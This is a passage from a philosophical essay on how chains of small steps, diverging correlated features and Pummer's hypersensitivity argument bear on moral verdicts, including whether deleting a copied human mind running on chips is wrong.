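| P5 | The program runs on chips connected like the neurons of a human brain |
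| P6 | The chips and the simulated world match those at C6 in every detail |

Nobody thinks that deleting a chess program wrongs it. It seems that a few more lines of code can't give a program a moral claim, and with enough cases added between these seven, every step could be that small. By this reasoning, the being at P6 has no claim. But it is in exactly the same state as the woman at C6, who kept her claim through every step from the other side.

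If both anchors are right, at least one of these chains contains a bad link, as with the two chains about the brain scan, unless the two beings' histories justify different verdicts.

Two chains of small steps can reach opposite verdicts about any case, even a clear one, so their conflict at C6 is no evidence that C6 is doubtful or that the truth lies somewhere in the middle. For example, one series could start with a single grain of sand, which isn't a heap, and add grains while keeping the verdict "not a heap". Another could start with a billion grains and remove them while keeping the verdict "heap". The two could meet at ten million grains piled in a cone, which is plainly a heap. Similarly, someone could extend the program chain backwards through C5, C4 and the rest until it met the other chain at C1, and so appear to prove that a woman with a cochlear implant has no moral claim.

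Comparing the chains becomes informative when judges ask what supports the verdict at each anchor instead of relying on the size of the steps. Perhaps deleting the chess program is harmless because the program has no experiences and wants nothing. That reason looks weak by P4 and weaker at P5, so the verdict "no claim" loses its support before the chains meet. A judge who thinks only living things can have claims will find the reason for "no claim" as good at P6 as at P0, and will say that the other chain went wrong when the last neuron disappeared. The chains don't settle which judge is right, but they show that the judges disagree about whether claims depend on living tissue or on experience, and can still agree about chess programs and cochlear implants.

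The remaining possibility is that history matters. The woman at C6 grew up, made friends and signed contracts, while the being at P6 only seems to remember doing so. This difference could well affect who owns her house, but it is much harder to see why it should affect whether anybody may delete her, since both beings would be equally surprised to learn which one they were. A builder can test whether judges think history matters by giving every judge both histories. If the groups who followed different chains still disagree about C6 and P6, and each judge gives the two beings different verdicts, history is probably the reason. If each judge now gives both beings the same verdict, the chain they followed had influenced them.

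Readers should be slightly suspicious of a single chain, because whoever picks the starting case can often pick the verdict. They can easily check for this by trying to build a rival chain from a different starting case to the opposite verdict.

### Features that separate at the extremes

Scott Alexander, whose murder pills example appeared earlier, describes another way for smooth verdicts to go wrong in *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* (2018). Two things that are closely correlated over the ordinary range can still diverge at the top. People with a strong grip usually have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip in the world probably doesn't have the strongest arms.

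Suppose we measure how pleasant people's lives feel and how far they get what they want, both in standard deviations from the average, and find a correlation of 0.8. If the distributions are ordinary bell curves, people who score *a* on pleasure will on average score 0.8*a* on getting what they want.

| Pleasure | Expected score for getting what she wants | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
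| 10 | 8 | 2 |

The gap grows in proportion to the distance from the average. Near the average it is too small to notice against ordinary variation between people, so judges who care about pleasure and judges who care about wants will agree about nearly everyone they meet. The last row is also far too optimistic, because no human has ever scored 10 and the correlation may not hold outside the measured range. An engineer who edits a copied mind for maximum pleasure might produce a being who feels wonderful but never does anything she once wanted to.

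Alexander compares moral theories to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the same track for a while, and a passenger on that stretch can take any of them, but then they split and go to different towns. He suspects that any moral rule, followed far enough, will end up a long way from much of what people mean by morality.

This is hard to detect from the curve. A chain that raised the woman's pleasure a little at each step would get smooth verdicts from both judges. An AI system that had learned from the early cases could follow either rule and still judge those cases very accurately, just as features A and B both fitted the labels in Kumar and colleagues' constructed example.

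The useful test is to write down two or more rules that fit the early verdicts about equally well and work out what each implies for the target case. If they imply the same verdict, it doesn't matter much which rule the judges were following. If they imply different verdicts, collecting more verdicts on cases where the rules agree won't help. The builder needs cases that have one feature without the other but are otherwise familiar. For example, a man who is perfectly content because his family hides his business's failure from him has the pleasure without the success, and people can judge his case without imagining any new technology. Such cases show which feature judges favour when they have to choose, though an interaction between the features could still change the answer further along the chain.

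### How costly is a sharp moral jump?

Some jumps may remain that definitions, laws, triggers and totals don't explain. Pummer calls this *hypersensitivity*, which occurs when a slight difference in one kind of property itself makes a radical difference in another. It would occur if a woman deserved hell rather than heaven because she uttered one more mild obscenity, or if a life were radically better than an otherwise identical one because it contained one fewer stubbed toe. He thinks that implying anything like this counts heavily against a theory.

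"Slight" and "radical" are vague and depend on context. A stubbed toe is small in the context of a lifetime but large in the minute after it happens. Pummer therefore also gives a comparative definition, by which there is some hypersensitivity when a single change makes at least as much difference as any number of other changes could make together, even though each of the others is at least as big.

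His main argument uses the series of pains that runs from two years of torture to a hangnail that lasts a very long time. Anyone who rejects a step in that series has to say that at some point a slightly milder pain is no worse than the one before it, however much longer it lasts. In *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, Pummer (2017) considers two ways to defend this claim.

Pummer argues against the view that extra years of suffering count for less and less, until further years add almost nothing, using an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. In one gamble, heads means you die at once, and tails means you suffer for some number of years and then die. In the other, heads means you eat a candy bar and then die, and tails means you suffer for many times as long. However long the first period of suffering is, it seems that some longer period would make the second gamble worse. If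 extra years eventually counted for almost nothing, the candy bar could outweigh any number of them.

Alternatively, a slight drop in intensity might outweigh any amount of time. Pummer calls this a kind of fanaticism about slight differences.

He also doesn't think people can escape the argument by denying that "worse than" is transitive. Suppose one pain in the series is worse than the original torture. If enough extra time makes the next, milder pain worse than that one, it should also be enough to keep the milder pain worse than the torture. This gives him a tolerance premise like the one in his population series, but it doesn't rely on transitivity.

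A critic might say that some of these differences aren't slight. In the population series, each step lowers the quality of billions of lives, and a billion small losses may add up to a big one, like the drops of milk. Pummer accepts this and divides the step into smaller ones, each of which makes one person slightly worse off. If the series breaks, it must break at one of these smaller steps, where no number of additional happy people could make up for one person's slight loss. This version assumes that many more happy people would make things radically better, which some philosophers reject. Pummer suggests they consider lives full of suffering instead, since hardly anyone denies that vastly more of those would be vastly worse.

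Pummer argues that it doesn't help to say the location of the break is indeterminate. He imagines a hundred worlds that are exactly alike in every natural respect, of which 99 are very good and one isn't good at all. Adding that it is indeterminate which world isn't good makes the claim less arbitrary but no more believable.

One argument for accepting some jumps in verdict between similar cases concerns suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* discusses the view that suffering so intense that the sufferer can't consent to it is worse than any amount of mild, bearable suffering. On this view, the threshold depends on the sufferer's psychological state rather than on a particular temperature or duration. That state depends on how intense the pain is, how long it lasts and what the person is like. Defenders can claim that there is a sharp step between bearable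 and unbearable suffering, but the view doesn't require one.

This is most convincing if people sometimes break. One more degree of heat might then make the whole mind collapse, and that degree would be a middle brick. The jump in value would follow a large psychological change, so there would be no hypersensitivity. If people instead pass from bearable to unbearable by tiny psychological steps, Pummer can repeat his argument about those steps and ask which of them no amount of milder suffering could outweigh. A defender who thinks, as Thomas suggests, that "better than" is vague can deny that there is always a yes-or-no answer to whether a given step can be outweighed.

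Consciousness might also justify a jump in moral verdict. If a slight physical change during anaesthesia takes a patient from faint experience to none, the moral difference follows from that loss of experience. Any strangeness comes from how brains relate to minds, not from the moral theory.

The alternatives are also hard to accept. Pummer ends the 2017 paper by asking which "dreadfully counterintuitive" position to adopt, since people who keep transitivity must reject one of the other claims, perhaps by accepting that enough hangnail pain is worse than torture. His argument therefore gives a reason to doubt a sharp moral jump, but a stronger reason can outweigh it.

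It has some force in the case of a copied mind. A judge might say that ending the woman is as wrong as killing an adult while she has one living neuron left, but no worse than deleting a file once that neuron is gone. This view is extreme by Pummer's comparison, because the last neuron makes more difference than all the others together and is no bigger than any of them. The judge could defend it by showing that experience stops at that neuron, but she would need evidence about experience. She could say instead that the wrongness decreases gradually as the tissue goes, but that would probably make killing a woman with half her neurons much less serious than killing anyone else, which 93 out of 100 judges rejected in the invented figures. Or she could give up the idea that living neurons matter in themselves, which I suspect many judges would find the easiest of the three to accept.
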